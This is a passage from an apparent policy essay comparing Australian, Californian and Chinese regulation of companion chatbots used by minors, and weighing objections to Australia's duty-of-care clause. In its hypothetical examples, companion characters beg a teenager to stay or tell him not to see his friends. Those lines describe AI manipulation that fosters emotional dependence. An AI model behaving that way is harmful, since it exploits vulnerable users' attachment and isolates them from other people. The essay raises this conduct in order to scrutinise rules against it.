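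California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition is broader than the one in Australia's codes, which refers to a friend or intimate partner. However, SB 243 imposes only narrow duties on operators. An operator must have a procedure for messages about suicide that includes a referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

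SB 243 does not forbid chatbots from fostering dependence. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use, but legislators removed that requirement. Under the law they passed, Sam's character could beg him to stay, provided the app reminded him every three hours that she was software. Kim and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that such reminders could make a chatbot less appealing, though a pop-up is a weaker change than a different way of speaking. SB 243 is easier to apply than the Australian clause because anyone can check whether the reminder appeared.

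China's wording is closer to Australia's. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that barred providers of human-like AI services from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers also had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases. The final measures, in force since July 2026, appear to go further for minors by barring virtual partners and relatives.

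| | Australia | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Probably late 2027 | 1 January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Approach to dependence | Protect children from simulated intimacy that fosters it | No direct rule | Bars design that aims at dependence |
| Romantic characters for minors | Allowed unless the clause or another rule applies | Allowed, with limits on sexual material | Appears to ban them |
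| What a regulator can check easily | Risk assessment | Reminders and published suicide procedure | Whether the service offers such characters to minors |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for recognised psychological harm | Yes, for actual damages or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No special right |

A rule about design goals lets a company argue in its defence that dependence was an accident. The Australian clause seems to rule out that defence, because a chatbot can foster dependence that nobody intended. A ban on virtual partners is simpler still, but it would remove Priya's harmless conversations along with the harmful ones, and would not cover an assistant that calls itself her only friend.

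China's approach also has a drawback that Australia might unintentionally copy. A provider can assess a child's dependence only by analysing the child's chats for signs of it. Rosewood might decide to score how attached each teenager has become, and that score would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to sell the teenager a subscription.

### The case for the Act

The government's main argument is that the existing law reacts too slowly. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a summary of the government's assessment of the reform, cites an independent review that found the framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online. The government responded to that review in April 2026 and the next month set out the principles for a duty of care in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026).

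Companions illustrate this argument well. Almost two years passed between eSafety's first request for the codes and the date they applied to chatbots, and the codes still did not cover what became the most common complaint in eSafety's survey. A general duty requires a company to look for new risks in its own product, which it knows far better than any regulator does. Greens Senator Sarah Hanson-Young compared it to the rules for food producers and toy manufacturers, according to Information Age. A toy manufacturer can't sell a dangerous toy just because no rule mentions that particular danger.

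Chaney's amendment slightly complicates the argument. Parliament would not have needed to name emotional dependence if a general duty already covered new harms. The amendment was probably needed because the bill tied the duty to defined kinds of harmful material and conduct, so new harms outside those definitions may need their own amendments.

### Vagueness, censorship and the lonely child

Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, called the law vague and ambiguous and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". This is a fair criticism of the chatbot clause. Psychologists disagree about when attachment becomes dependence, and Priya's exchange shows that two sensible people could apply the wording differently. Many legal standards, such as negligence, are also broad, and courts and regulators make them specific over time. But a broken arm is easier to recognise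 than a relationship that has replaced others, and a small company can't wait ten years for case law. eSafety could answer much of the objection by publishing worked examples before the duty begins.

The Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, also objected on free speech grounds. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party warned that the September draft would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" and leave too much to the minister. Critics quoted by TechRadar called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship, and the United States gave a similar warning after the law passed. Mallesons, which had no party interest, also noted a possible chilling effect on free expression.

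These concerns are serious for a duty that covers news, politics and social media. The government addressed some of them by excluding certain material from what platforms must suppress, including public health, harm reduction, public interest and religious material, according to the Senate committee's report. There is a real dispute over whether these exclusions are wide enough, but it mostly concerns posts written by people.

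The objection carries less weight against the chatbot clause. A character that tells Sam not to see his friends isn't expressing any citizen's opinion, and Rosewood can still let the same character say it to an adult. The objection is stronger where users write the characters that others talk to, and where a teenager may have good reasons to want a sad or possessive character in a story. A careful provider would distinguish a jealous lover in a scene from a character that tries to stop the user from going to dinner.

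Industry objects that lawmakers are copying rules from social media. Ambrose makes this case against content restrictions, blanket bans and age checks, and warns against moral panic. She favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The list of design features is open to the objection that it copies social media rules. The intimacy clause is closer to what she recommends, because it concerns one behaviour that hardly exists on social media. Whether the harm from that behaviour is documented depends on how much evidence a legislature should demand. Companies could have produced better evidence than anyone else, because they hold the records of users' conversations.

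The most serious objection to the clause is that it could harm children who have few people to talk to. eSafety's survey found higher companion use among children with a mental health condition and among teenagers who were not straight. For some of them, a warm character may offer comfort that nobody nearby does. A company afraid of breaching the clause could make its chatbot cold, answering "I'm lonely" with a disclaimer and a phone number, or exclude everyone under 18.

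The wording allows a better response, because a companion can be warm without replacing people. Mia's character, for example, is kind to her and sends her to her sister. But a company has to train and test for that balance. Character.AI had more safety staff than the other three companies eSafety questioned, yet it closed its open-ended chats to teenagers instead. If other providers do the same before late 2027, there will be few companions left for the clause to improve, and the children who still want one will be using accounts that list them as adults.
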